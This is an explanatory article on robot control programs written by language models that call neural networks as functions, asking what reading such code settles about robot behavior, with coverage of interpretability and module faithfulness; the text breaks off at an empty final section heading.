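# Programs written by language models that call neural networks: what reading the code tells you about behavior

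## How a generated program uses neural networks as functions

In robotics, a policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers have long written policies by hand as computer programs, which takes time and expertise, and a new task often requires a new program. Since 2022, language models have been able to write these programs from plain instructions such as "put the moka pot on the stove". The result looks like ordinary Python, and a person can read it in a minute or two. Neural networks do the hard parts of the job, and the program calls each of them the way it would call a square root function. One network finds the pot in the camera image, another checks whether the gripper is holding it, and a third moves the fingers around the handle.

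A robot policy that combines readable code with neural networks is a *hybrid policy*. Its *control code* is the readable program, which determines which functions to call, in what order and with what arguments. Any function it calls is a *callee*, and a callee is *learned* if a neural network computes it. The people who set up the robot choose in advance a fixed set of functions for perception, planning and movement, called the *primitive API* (application programming interface). While the program runs, the surrounding software can keep an *execution trace*, which records every call with its arguments and return value, often with camera images from just before and after the call.

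### Code as Policies

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from Google's robotics group, gave this arrangement its standard form. The prompt opens with import statements, such as `from utils import get_pos, put_first_on_second`, which list the functions the language model may use. A few worked examples follow, each an instruction written as a Python comment and then the code that carries it out. The user's new instruction goes at the end as one more comment. OpenAI had trained the model, Codex, to complete code, so it continues the prompt with plausible next lines, which are the control code.

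Before anything moves, the software checks that the program has no import statements, no variable names beginning with two underscores and no calls to Python's `exec` or `eval` functions. It then runs the program with `exec`, supplying a dictionary of permitted functions. The check blocks some kinds of unsafe code but does not test whether the motions make sense.

In one of the paper's examples, the instruction was to move a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, for as long as it lay to the left of a blue bowl. Codex wrote a three-line `while` loop, although the prompt contained no example of one. On each pass, the loop compares the horizontal positions of the block and the bowl and moves the block another 5 cm if it is still to the left.

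On a real robot, finding each position in that loop starts with running a neural network. The program passes the camera image and the phrase "red block" to an *open-vocabulary detector*, a network that returns the regions of an image it scores as matching a text phrase. Liang and colleagues used two such detectors off the shelf, MDETR for the tabletop robot and ViLD for a mobile one. Each returns a box and a mask, which is the set of pixels that belong to the object. A depth camera supplies the distance to those pixels. Engineers have already measured where the camera sits relative to the arm, so the software can convert the pixels and their distances to a position in the robot's own coordinates. `put_first_on_second` then moves a suction gripper over that position, lowers it until it touches something, and switches the suction on.

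A function's name does not reveal whether it runs a neural network, and the control code that calls it would read the same either way. On the real tabletop, `put_first_on_second` is a fixed script, but elsewhere in the paper Liang and colleagues give CLIPort, a neural network that picks and places objects from a verbal description, as an example of what could be used instead. `get_obj_names` sounds like a perception function, but on the real robots it returns a list of objects that people supplied beforehand.

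The generated code can also call a language model while it runs. In a line such as `parse_obj('the left most block')`, a separately prompted model writes and runs more code to work out which object the English phrase means. The *Code as Policies* project page describes the whole system as several prompts that specialize the model for different jobs, connected by function calls in the generated code. The software parses the program to find calls to undefined functions, then has the model write those functions and any undefined functions they call in turn.

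In simulation, the programs succeeded in 80% of trials on multi-step tasks where both the instructions and the objects were absent from the prompt. A language model that planned in plain English succeeded in 64%, and CLIPort in none. On spatial reasoning tasks, the programs succeeded in 62% of trials and CLIPort in almost none. However, these tests replaced the neural detector with a scripted one, so the figures measure how well Codex wrote programs and are little evidence of how those programs perform when a neural network detects the objects. Liang and colleagues show demonstrations on physical robots but give no success rates for them, and they note in an appendix that many real-world failures could be traced to inaccurate detections.

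### A program for a moka pot

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents for robots, uses putting a moka pot on a stove as its running example. This is one of the kitchen tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation problems. The program below would do the task with a single arm. Its function names are invented, but each has a close counterpart in a published system.

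```
 1  BURNER = (0.42, -0.18, 0.03)      # meters, measured beforehand
 2  def put_pot_on_stove():
 3      for attempt in range(3):
 4          image, depth = get_observation()
 5          found = detect(image, "moka pot")
 6          found = [d for d in found if d.score >= 0.5]
 7          if not found:
 8              return "no pot found"
 9          pot = max(found, key=lambda d: d.score)
10          move_above(to_3d(pot.mask, depth))
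11          grasp_skill("grasp the moka pot by the handle", timeout=20)
12          image, depth = get_observation()
13          if ask_vlm(image, "Is the gripper holding the moka pot?") == "yes":
14              place_at(BURNER)
15              return "done"
16          open_gripper()
17      return "gave up"
```

Line 3 allows up to three attempts. In each attempt, the program takes a picture, runs the detector to look for a moka pot, discards any region with a score below 0.5 and moves the arm above the best remaining one. On line 11, a neural controller takes over the arm for at most 20 seconds. The program then takes a new picture and sends it with a question about the gripper to a vision-language model, a network that accepts images along with text. If the answer is "yes", the arm carries the pot to the burner. After any other answer, the gripper opens and the loop starts again.

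An execution trace of one run might look like this, leaving out the camera images and the plain bookkeeping:

| Attempt | Line | Call | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | `detect` | two regions, scores 0.83 and 0.41 |
| 1 | 10 | `move_above` | finished |
| 1 | 11 | `grasp_skill` | stopped after 14 seconds |
| 1 | 13 | `ask_vlm` | "no" |
| 1 | 16 | `open_gripper` | finished |
| 2 | 5 | `detect` | one region, score 0.79 |
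| 2 | 10 | `move_above` | finished |
| 2 | 11 | `grasp_skill` | stopped after 11 seconds |
| 2 | 13 | `ask_vlm` | "yes" |
| 2 | 14 | `place_at` | finished |

The trace shows which path the program took and what each network returned, but somebody would have to look at the images to check whether the gripper really was empty when the model answered "no". Working systems keep much more detailed records. According to *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), ASPIRE, a system whose agents debug robot programs, logs the inputs, outputs and return status of every call, with camera frames from before and after. It also logs candidate grasps, object poses and motion-planning results.

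### Three kinds of learned callee

The detector on line 5 takes an image and a phrase and returns a list of regions with scores. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents a similar function built on SAM 3, a segmentation network from Meta. The network determines which pixels count as a moka pot and what score they get. The control code contributes only the cutoff, and what a cutoff of 0.5 means depends on how this particular network assigns scores. The phrase reads like a label in the code, but it is in effect a setting of the network. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, MDETR found the blocks more reliably under the word "square" than under "block". Some other networks also return values for the program to use. The mobile robot system in *MoCaP* (Cai, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) uses one to propose grasps for an object that SAM 3 has outlined, then uses conventional geometry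 to reject grasps that would cause a collision or that the arm cannot reach.

Line 13 is a *model query*, a call that sends a question to a language or vision-language model and uses the answer as a value in the program. The input is text, usually with an image, and the output is text or a yes or no. The question can be about almost anything. A program in Fu and colleagues' system can draw several candidate masks on a photograph and use Gemini 3 Pro to choose which object to pick up. *RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower query. Its function `is_task_complete` takes the current observation and a goal in words, for instance that the black bowl is in the gripper's grasp, and returns 1 or 0. In either form, the network's answer determines whether a condition holds, and therefore which branch of the program runs. A reader can see both branches in the code, but not what the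 answer will depend on.

The call on line 11 starts a *learned skill*, a neural controller that moves the robot until it stops or something stops it. Many learned skills are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), neural policies that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. Wang and colleagues write the behavior of a VLA as

$$\tilde{a}_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$ (camera images and the state of its joints and gripper) and $\tilde{a}_t$ is the action that the network $\pi$ produces in response. The calculation repeats at every time step with a fresh observation and the same instruction. No term in it tests whether the robot has reached the goal. If an object slips out of the gripper on the way, Wang and colleagues point out, the policy may carry on and go through the motions of placing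 it with nothing in its fingers.

On line 11, the network determines where the fingers go, which side they approach from and how they respond to contact. The control code starts the skill, sets its instruction and limits how long it may run. The skill changes the world instead of returning a value, so the program needs lines 12 and 13 to check what happened.

RoboDuo is the published work most similar to the moka-pot program. Its generated code has one VLA attempt the whole task and then calls `is_task_complete`. If that returns 0, the code works through a list of shorter steps with a second VLA, checking each step and trying it at most three times. In 4,000 simulated episodes, these programs called the second VLA 21,771 times, and more than half of those calls were attempts to grasp something. Reading one of these programs tells you the order of the attempts and what triggers each one, but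 the two VLAs produce all the movement.

### Programs, tool calls and end-to-end policies

A VLA can also do the whole job alone. It takes images and the sentence "put the moka pot on the stove" as input and outputs motor commands. Roboticists call this an *end-to-end policy*. Its behavior depends on the network's learned weights, and there is no equivalent of line 6 or line 13 to read.

A planner that picks one tool call at a time falls between the two. SayCan, another Google system from 2022, has a set of trained skills, each described in plain language. Li and colleagues explain that a language model scores how well each description fits the instruction, while a learned value function estimates whether the skill can succeed from where the robot is now. The robot executes the skill with the best combined score, and the process repeats. Newer planners issue structured calls, also one at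 a time, and some can call a VLA. A step-by-step planner can use exactly the same networks that a program would call.

A tool-calling planner leaves a transcript of the choices it made, so if the grasp succeeded, the transcript doesn't show what would have followed a failure. The moka-pot program specifies before the robot moves that the gripper opens and the loop repeats if the grasp fails. Li and colleagues make the same distinction, counting something as a program if it specifies behavior ahead of time and people can store it, compare versions and edit it. For example, someone in the household can change line 1 to have the robot put the pot on another burner.

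Code also has an advantage when a task involves numbers. Liang and colleagues asked 51 questions about picking out objects and positions from spatial descriptions. A language model answered 98% correctly by writing code, while the same kind of model answered 58% correctly when it reasoned step by step in English and 35% when it answered directly.

The boundary between programs and tool calls has blurred since 2022. The agent in MoCaP writes a short Python program, runs it, receives a new image and a report of what failed, and uses both to write the next program. Each program's branches are fixed in advance, but a model determines what comes next after each run, much as a tool-calling planner does. RoboDuo's agent writes only once, at the start of the episode. To draw conclusions from control code, a reader therefore needs to know whether it covers the whole episode or only the next half minute.

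### From module networks to coding agents

Researchers combined neural networks under a readable plan before language models could write code. In 2016, Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks to answer questions about pictures. A parser turned each question into a layout of small networks with jobs such as finding an object or describing it, and training adjusted the modules together. Researchers later tested whether such modules really do the jobs they are named for. Soon after *Code as Policies*, VisProg (Tanmay Gupta and Aniruddha Kembhavi, 2022) and ViperGPT (Dídac Surís, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick, 2023) applied this approach to pictures again, with a language model in place of the parser. In both systems, the model writes a short program that calls existing vision networks, and the program's output is the answer.

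By 2026 the program was no longer written in a single completion of a prompt. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes a coordinator that assigns coding agents to individual tasks. Each agent writes a program, runs it, diagnoses the failure from the trace and repairs the code. Repairs that pass validation go into a library for use on other tasks. In one set of simulated experiments, the agents developed 60 programs this way, debugging each on 15 starting arrangements of the scene.

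In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a person watches the robot fail and says what went wrong, for example that the grasp was too high. The agent uses the trace to find the responsible line or call and rewrites the program. After at most five rounds of expert correction per task, the resulting programs closed a drawer in 9 of 10 trials, while programs in the original *Code as Policies* style never succeeded. The VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ did better at putting a block in a basket, with 10 successes to the corrected programs' 7. The rival systems received no corrections, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of feedback than about programs as such.

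Learned skills are the newest functions that programs call. Fu and colleagues found that programs remain brittle at tasks like pouring or inserting a plug, where the robot must react continuously to contact. They suggested leaving such movements to a vision-language-action model (VLA) while the code handles task logic and recovery. RoboDuo, later the same year, divides the work this way, which also means that less of the robot's behavior can be read from the code.

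### The claim that code is interpretable

Liang and colleagues list as a benefit that their policies are "interpretable as they are represented in code", which makes them easy to modify and reuse. Chen and colleagues make a similar claim in 2026, contrasting their "modular, interpretable" programs with VLAs, which they call black boxes. This is largely true. In the moka-pot program, anyone can find the retry limit, see which phrase goes to the detector or raise the threshold, and a trace often helps narrow a failure down to one call. But the tools that Chen and colleagues' programs rely on include pretrained foundation models, open-vocabulary detectors and grasp generators, and reading the program doesn't show how these produce their outputs.

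People may have to rely on reading the code for safety. In *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, which presented the method to a general audience, Liang and Zeng (2022) warned that generated programs could cause unintended behavior on physical hardware unless someone checks them manually each time. They proposed limiting the functions a program can access, but conceded that new combinations of familiar functions would need more work to be equally safe. A manual check means reading the control code, so its value depends on what the reader can learn from that code.

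Reading the moka-pot program settles some statements about the robot's behavior but not others. Its seventeen lines guarantee that one call of `put_pot_on_stove` starts the grasping skill at most three times, whatever the networks return. When the function returns "done", we can conclude that the pot is on the burner only if the vision-language model answered correctly and the placing routine did what its name describes. The code can't show in what share of attempts the fingers close on the handle. To find that out, somebody has to run the robot, or test the network that moves it or examine its internals. The question is how much of what people want to know about a robot's behavior falls into each of these three categories.

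## What the text of the program settles by itself

The strongest claim a reader can make about a hybrid policy is that something will always hold, whatever the neural networks return. A reader can support such a claim without testing the detector or running the robot, using only the control code and a clear statement of what each function it calls may do. The people who set up the primitive API declare which inputs each function accepts, what kind of value it returns and what effects it may have on the world. For example, `detect` takes an image and a phrase, returns a finite list of regions with scores between 0 and 1, and moves nothing.

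Let $P$ be a program that calls the functions $f_1, \dots, f_k$. For each callee $f_i$, let $F_i$ be the set of all functions that keep to its declaration, including those that are hopeless at the job. Let $W$ be the set of situations in which the robot might start. A property $\varphi$ of the robot's behavior is *text-settled* if

$$\forall g_1 \in F_1, \dots, \forall g_k \in F_k,\ \forall w \in W:\quad P[g_1, \dots, g_k] \text{ started in } w \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

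where $P[g_1, \dots, g_k]$ is the same program with each $g_i$ in place of $f_i$. If a callee uses randomness or remembers earlier calls, $\varphi$ must hold for every sequence of results that the declaration allows.

Applying the definition means imagining an opponent who tries to make the property fail by choosing every return value and effect, within what the declarations allow. The property is text-settled exactly when no choice makes it fail.

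The declarations don't cover accuracy. A detector that labels a toaster "moka pot" with a score of 0.99 satisfies its declaration, because it returned a region and a score in the right range. Guarantees that depend on an assumption about how often a network is right are weaker, because someone has to establish the assumption separately.

### Sorting the properties of the moka-pot program

The moka-pot program calls eight functions. Suppose that each returns without raising an error, and that only `move_above`, `grasp_skill`, `place_at` and `open_gripper` may move the robot.

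A reader can then answer most questions about the order of calls from the text alone. The program calls `place_at` only if the model query just before it returned "yes". It starts the grasping skill only after the detector has returned a region with a score of at least 0.5 and `move_above` has finished. A reader can also find faults this way, without running the robot. After any answer other than the exact string "yes", line 16 opens the gripper wherever the skill has left the arm. If the model answers "Yes." with a capital letter and a period while the gripper is holding the pot, the program commands the gripper to open.

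The program's text also settles which functions it can ever call, as long as none of those functions can run new code. In the system of Liang and colleagues, calls such as `parse_obj` break this condition because a model writes code during the run, which someone who read the program beforehand has not seen. To know what the robot might call, a reader therefore needs to check the dictionary of permitted functions as well as the program.

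Code can also limit a network's output after the call returns. Line 14 always passes the same three numbers to `place_at`, because they come from line 1 and no network touches them. Line 10 is different. It sends the arm above whatever position `to_3d` computes from the detector's mask, and no line checks that this position is over the counter. Two more lines would help:

```
x, y, z = to_3d(pot.mask, depth)
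x = min(max(x, 0.10), 0.60)
```

If `to_3d` returns ordinary numbers, the $x$ coordinate now lies between 10 and 60 cm whatever the detector does. But Python's floating-point numbers include NaN ("not a number"), which software often uses for missing depth readings, and NaN passes through the second line unchanged. The text of the program settles the bound only if the declaration of `to_3d` rules NaN out or another line of code rejects it.

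Whether a loop is sure to end depends on how it is written. `for attempt in range(3)` ends after at most three passes if every callee returns. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a robot has to move right until it sees an apple, and Codex wrote a `while` loop that keeps setting a sideways velocity for as long as the detector reports no apple. The detector's declaration allows it never to report one, in which case the loop never ends. With a counter or a time limit, the text would settle that the loop stops. Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, found that programs written by StarCoder, an openly available code model, commonly got stuck in loops even in a simulator where every perception function returned the truth.

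### A skill with access to the motors

The properties sorted so far mostly concern calls and their arguments. People usually care more about physical outcomes, such as whether the pot stays upright or the arm stays clear of a mug. Because of line 11, the text of the moka-pot program settles almost none of these outcomes.

`grasp_skill` may send any command to the motors for up to 20 seconds. A function that lifts the pot by its handle fits this declaration, but so does one that sweeps the mug off the counter or one that throws the pot on the floor. For nearly any physical property, the opponent can find a permitted skill that violates it. The text doesn't even establish that the pot reaches the stove only through line 14, since the grasping skill could carry it there during its 20 seconds and let go.

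Engineers can recover some guarantees by putting ordinary code between the skill and the motors. If every command passes through a function that caps the requested gripper speed at 5 cm per second, and the same code enforces the 20-second limit, the skill can command at most 1 meter of gripper travel per call, or 3 meters over the three attempts. Both limits follow from the text, whichever network produces the commands, but they apply only to the commands. To conclude that the gripper itself moves no further, an engineer also needs to know that the motors follow their commands and that nobody bumps the arm.

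### From readable code to an interpretable policy

Researchers often move directly from the readability of a program to a conclusion about the whole policy. *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026) describes its generated script as a "transparent, human-readable artifact" that users can inspect and refine, and adds that purely neural approaches lack this property. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

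1. A person can read and understand the control code.
2. The control code determines what the robot does.
3. A person who understands what determines a robot's behavior can explain and predict that behavior.

A policy is interpretable if all three are true, and for some policies they nearly are. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents programs that choose between rules for scheduling work. One of them selects a rule that favors the largest remaining workload if $1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST$ is greater than zero. The letters stand for measured features of the current situation. For instance, $AO$ is high when operations are available, and $ST$ is high when operation times vary a lot. The code shows everything that affects the choice, so a person with a calculator can work out which rule the program will select.

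In a hybrid policy, the control code alone does not determine what the robot does. Two robots could run the same moka-pot program on networks with different weights. One robot's grasping skill was trained on people lifting pots by the handle. The other's was trained on people lifting them by the lid, and it ignores the words "by the handle" in its instruction, as learned skills sometimes do. Someone who understands every line of the program knows the same things about both robots, yet one lifts the pot and the other pulls off the lid. Anything the text settles must be the same for both robots, so the text does not settle whether the robot lifts the pot.

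A program's behavior can also change when an engineer upgrades a detector and leaves the code alone. Liang and colleagues present this as an advantage, noting that better perception and control algorithms can directly improve what the generated policies can do. They are right, and the advantage exists because so much of the behavior comes from outside the code.

A program of one line raises a different difficulty:

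```
while True: act(vla(get_image(), "put the moka pot on the stove"))
```

Any programmer can understand this program at a glance, but it is also an end-to-end policy, which people contrast with readable programs. If readable code were enough to make a policy interpretable, wrapping any vision-language-action model (VLA) in a loop would make it interpretable.

Ruling this out as a serious program would require a test other than readability, presumably one of how much of the behavior the code determines. If an engineer replaced most of the moka-pot program with a single call to a skill that fetches and places the pot, the code would be shorter and easier to read, but it would determine less of the behavior, so a reader would learn less from it. RoboDuo's programs are partly like this, since each begins by giving a VLA the entire task.

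### Understanding the parts and simulating the whole

A distinction in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) helps explain why the argument is persuasive. The essay separates several things people mean by a "transparent" model. A model is *simulatable* if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation that produces the output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The essay mainly concerns models that make predictions from labeled data, but both ideas also apply to robot policies.

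A hybrid policy is not simulatable, because nobody can work through a detector's weights by hand. The control code alone is nearly simulatable. Given an execution trace with all the return values, a person can replay the moka-pot program in a minute or two and confirm that it took the right branches. Before the run, they have to guess those values. Someone who sees a moka pot in a photograph of the counter and predicts that `detect` will find it may well be right, but they are substituting their own eyesight for the network and have no basis for the prediction in the code.

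Decomposability looks easier to claim, because each call in the moka-pot program has a short explanation, such as "find the pot" or "check the grip". But these explanations come from function names and arguments, and a name describes what somebody intended the network to compute. Lipton warned against accepting this kind of transparency blindly. In a linear model, the weight connecting vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Either weight seems easy to interpret, but the two interpretations contradict each other.

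*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that uses the same categories, adds the condition that a model with understandable parts is simulatable only if it is self-contained enough for a person to reason about it as a whole. Hybrid policies fail this condition. The text of the moka-pot program, for example, does not include the weights of three networks it calls.

Lipton also argued that rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Similarly, a seventeen-line control program is easy to read, but one that has grown through many rounds of automatic repair may not be.

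### How readable structure narrows the possibilities

Defenders of readable code rightly reply that a reader who can't predict what the robot will do can still rule out many behaviors and say where the others come from.

In the moka-pot program, each attempt ends with no pot found, a "yes" or some other answer. With at most three attempts, there are seven possible paths through the code. `ask_vlm` could return any text, but the comparison on line 13 reduces it to two outcomes. The one-line program has a single path, whatever the robot does.

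The structure also helps explain failures. A call is *decisive* for some behavior if replacing its return value or effect with another permitted one would change that behavior. Suppose the pot has ended up on the floor. The moving arm may have knocked it over on line 10, the skill may have dropped it on line 11, or `place_at` may have missed the stove. The model may also have wrongly answered "no", after which line 16 opened the gripper. An investigator can check these possibilities against the trace and the camera images. A text-settled property has no decisive calls, so if such a property fails, either a callee broke its declaration or the software ran the code incorrectly.

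The strength of this reply depends on how much of the behavior the code controls. It is strong for a program with short skills and frequent checks, but has no force for one that runs a vision-language-action model (VLA) in a loop.

### Whether people predict these programs correctly

Researchers could test the premise that understanding a program leads to correct prediction. They could show people a program and a scene, ask what the robot will do, and then run the program. Searches found no published study that did this with robot programs that call neural networks and were written by a language model.

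The most closely related study is *Summarization Programs* (2022), in which a model summarizes a document through a program of neural modules, with steps such as compressing or paraphrasing a sentence. Three experts, all among the paper's authors, studied 10 examples and then tried to predict the programs for 31 unseen documents. The paper concludes that the programs are potentially good explanations of the model's reasoning. However, the sample is tiny and far from typical, and the experts predicted which steps the model would take, which is easier to read off a program than what each network will return.

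Nobody has settled how to run such a study. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no standard protocol exists for measuring simulatability, and uses multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) conjectures that human evaluations of program policies are rare because participants must understand both programming and the application. It proposes a score based on language models instead. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also avoids human participants because of the cost, and uses proxy measures of simulatability. Such substitutes need care with hybrid policies, because any score that depends only on the control code would be the same for the robot that lifts the pot and the one that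 pulls off the lid.

### Automatic checks on the text

Software can check control code too. *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) describes a check for *behavior trees*, a common format for robot programs. The leaves of a behavior tree are skills and conditions, and the nodes above them control the order in which they run. For instance, a sequence node runs its children in turn until one fails, while a fallback node tries them until one succeeds. Before writing a tree, the coding agent queries the robot for a list of its skills with their parameters, the permitted node types and, optionally, some templates. A gate on the robot then rejects any tree that doesn't parse, or that uses an unknown skill, a forbidden node type or a parameter of the wrong type.

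Everything this gate checks can be settled by reading the program, but a program that passes can still fail at its task. Gemma4:31b, a small open model, was tested without templates on 60 simulated tasks. It passed the gate on its first try in 51 cases, and retries brought the number of valid trees to 55. The robot completed only 30 tasks, so 25 valid trees failed. Most of these stopped with an error, typically because of faulty logic such as trying to grasp an object with a full gripper. Templates raised the number of completed tasks to 50. The larger Sonnet 4.6 completed 56 without templates and 58 with them.

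Perception didn't contribute to those failures, because the simulated skills were deterministic. On a physical robot with a neural detector, the gate can check that the requested object class exists, but not whether the detector recognizes the object. It also doesn't compare the tree with what the person wanted. When Salfity and colleagues asked for things the robot couldn't do, the agent refused in only 5 to 7 of 10 cases. For "call the elevator", it produced a valid tree that makes the robot drive somewhere and wait. The text was more useful as a test plan. The researchers tried every logical path of the trees on the physical robot, and for one task they blocked the robot three times to confirm that it would back up, retry and finally go home.

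RoboEval, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built, checks the order of events. It runs each program in a symbolic simulator, a simple model of the world made of lists of rooms, objects and people, and tests the resulting trace against rules in temporal logic. For the moka-pot program, one such rule would be

$$(\neg\,\text{place}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{yes}) \ \lor\ \mathcal{G}\,\neg\,\text{place}$$

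where $\mathcal{U}$ means "until" and $\mathcal{G}$ means "at every step". Either the robot doesn't place anything until it gets a "yes", or it never places anything at all. The benchmark needs rules like this because a correct final answer isn't enough. A program that reports how many conference rooms lack markers must have visited all of them first.

Hu and colleagues tested five language models on 16 tasks, each phrased in five ways, with 50 programs per phrasing. GPT-4 produced no correct programs for 1 of the 80 prompts, and StarCoder produced none for 39. Many failures involved the instruction to "come back and tell me" something. The programs often didn't record the robot's starting location, so they couldn't send it back. An attentive reader could have spotted the missing line.

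RoboEval tests each program on a handful of starting situations, which is weaker than proving that it works in all of them. It also assumes perfect perception. On the real robot, the function `is_in_room` uses a vision-language model to check whether an object is present, but in the simulator it looks the object up in a list. Hu and colleagues come closer to the opponent in the definition when they use the simulator to screen programs before deployment. They run each program five times with randomly chosen locations and human replies, and ask for a new program if any run produces an error. This screening improved the results of all five models.

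NeSyRo, described in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025), can act on the world before its program is final. A language model writes a formal specification of the task along with the code. A satisfiability solver, which determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, then checks the code against the specification. Next, the system scores each skill call in turn. A planner gives a 1 if the skill's preconditions hold in what the robot has observed so far and a 0 if they don't, and a small language model estimates how plausible the skill is. If the product of the two scores is too low, the system writes and runs a short "probe" program to gather the missing information, for instance by testing whether a drawer is locked, and then revises the code.

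On a real robot with incomplete information, NeSyRo succeeded in 57.5% of trials, against 10.6% for the method of Liang and colleagues, and took 7 irreversible actions against 53. The text checks account for little of this. In simulation, Ahn and colleagues also tested a version that had the solver check but no planner and no probes. Averaging their success rates over four levels of missing information gives:

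| Task type | Plain generated code | With solver check | Full NeSyRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 39% | 39% | 76% |
| Opening drawers | 39% | 46% | 78% |
| Tasks in the dark | 50% | 49% | 74% |
| Multi-step tasks | 15% | 21% | 48% |
| All | 36% | 39% | 69% |

The solver added about 3 percentage points and the rest of the system about 30. The solver's gain may be small partly because the same language model writes both the code and the specification, so a misunderstanding can appear in both and pass the check. Probing can also change the program, so the version a person reads at the start may not be the one that runs. In one real-robot trial, the first version put a die in the middle drawer. After the probes, the final version removed some trash from the top drawer and put the die there instead.

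NeSyRo treats its observations as facts. The solver and the planner work with statements such as `is_locked(drawer)`, and on the real robot an object detector supplies the objects' identities and positions. If the detector misidentifies a piece of trash as a die, the code can satisfy the specification and every precondition while the robot puts the trash in the drawer.

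## Whether a perception function computes what its name says

The moka-pot program relies on its detector just as NeSyRo does. To draw conclusions from line 5, a reader needs to know how well the network's output matches the function name `detect` and the phrase "moka pot".

*Module-wise faithfulness* is the degree to which each called network computes what its name and its place in the program indicate. It is separate from how often the whole system succeeds. A moka pot detector that misses half the pots in a dim kitchen but almost never returns anything else does the job in its name, though badly. A detector that returns any shiny metal object does a different job, but if the pot is the only such object in the kitchen, the robot may succeed every time and the trace will look perfect. The program can then fail as soon as someone puts a metal kettle on the counter, and a reader would have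 found no sign of the problem in the code or the earlier runs.

### Correct programs with unfaithful modules

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, introduced the term and a way to measure it. They studied neural module networks, in which a readable plan connects small networks that researchers train together. Their visual task was NLVR2, a set of sentences about pairs of photographs, which a model has to label true or false. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

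```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

An ordinary object detector first proposes 36 boxes in each image. `find` gives each box a probability of containing a dog, `filter` lowers the probability for dogs that aren't black, and `count` turns the probabilities into a number.

Subramanian and colleagues supplied the programs themselves, so that errors in writing programs would not distort the results. They trained the modules on up to 26,311 examples, with the true-or-false label as the only feedback. Experts drew the boxes that each step should select in 536 other examples. The researchers compared these with the boxes to which the module gave a probability above 0.5 and computed an F1 score, which is high only if the module selects most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. The highest attainable score was 0.89, because the object detector did not propose a suitable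 box for every object.

The most accurate module network labeled 71.2% of the sentences correctly. LXMERT, the network it was built on, reached 71.7% without modules. The module network's faithfulness score was 0.11. In one example, `count` gave the correct answer, three, although `find` had assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. Someone who read that program and saw the correct answer would naturally assume that the network had found three objects and counted them.

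The 0.11 score depends partly on the scoring method. It rises to 0.25 if boxes that partly overlap a correct one don't count as mistakes, and to 0.39 if the average is over uses of a module instead of over examples. This network still scored lowest under every method Subramanian and colleagues tried, out of the six networks they compared.

The score also can't distinguish a module that does its job badly from one that does a different job. `find` averaged 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, perhaps only because small, rare objects are hard to detect. But when `count` is right and the output of `find` is meaningless, some part of the network has evidently detected the objects, so difficulty detecting them doesn't explain the failure.

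### How one module takes over another's work

If training scores only the final answer, it doesn't reward `find` for finding dogs when a later module can get the answer without it. In the network that scored 0.11, `count` received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, and it had enough trainable parameters to do some of the recognition itself.

Subramanian and colleagues tried replacing this module with a plain sum of the probabilities, $\sum_i p_i$. A sum has no parameters to train and no access to the image, so training can improve the count only by improving what `find` and `filter` return. But a sum counts badly, because twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object, and two overlapping boxes around one dog add up to two. A compromise called graph-count learns to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes. It has fewer than 300 parameters and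 no access to the image.

The modules also received unintended information through the word representations. LXMERT computes its representation of each word from the whole sentence, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may already include the color. `find[car]` can then learn to select only red cars, which leaves nothing for `filter[red]` to remove. In one example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the sentence also contained "eating" and these llamas weren't eating. The researchers prevented this by blanking out every word that the module wasn't supposed to use. Separately, they pretrained `find` and `filter` on another dataset with labeled boxes.

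| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible `count` with access to the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Plain sum | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pretrained `find` and `filter` | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The last network was 2.5 percentage points less accurate but scored more than four times as high. That score was still only about half of what was attainable.

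The researchers found a similar pattern in DROP, a set of questions about written passages that call for counting, sorting or arithmetic. They added a module called `extract-answer`, which predicts the answer directly from the passage without any reasoning steps. When the system had no example programs to learn from, this module raised the system's answer score from 60.8 to 63.5. It also made the other modules less faithful, raising their average error from 6.9 to 9.5. Whenever the system chose `extract-answer`, the more readable modules were not trained.

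Leaving out a module can do similar damage. Without one that picks the largest number, a question about the longest touchdown becomes just `find[touchdown]`, and `find` has to learn to pick the longest one. Making modules more faithful didn't always lower accuracy, though. Training some of the DROP modules directly on the outputs they should produce cut the average error from 11.2 to 6.5, while the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

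### Whether faithful modules work better in new programs

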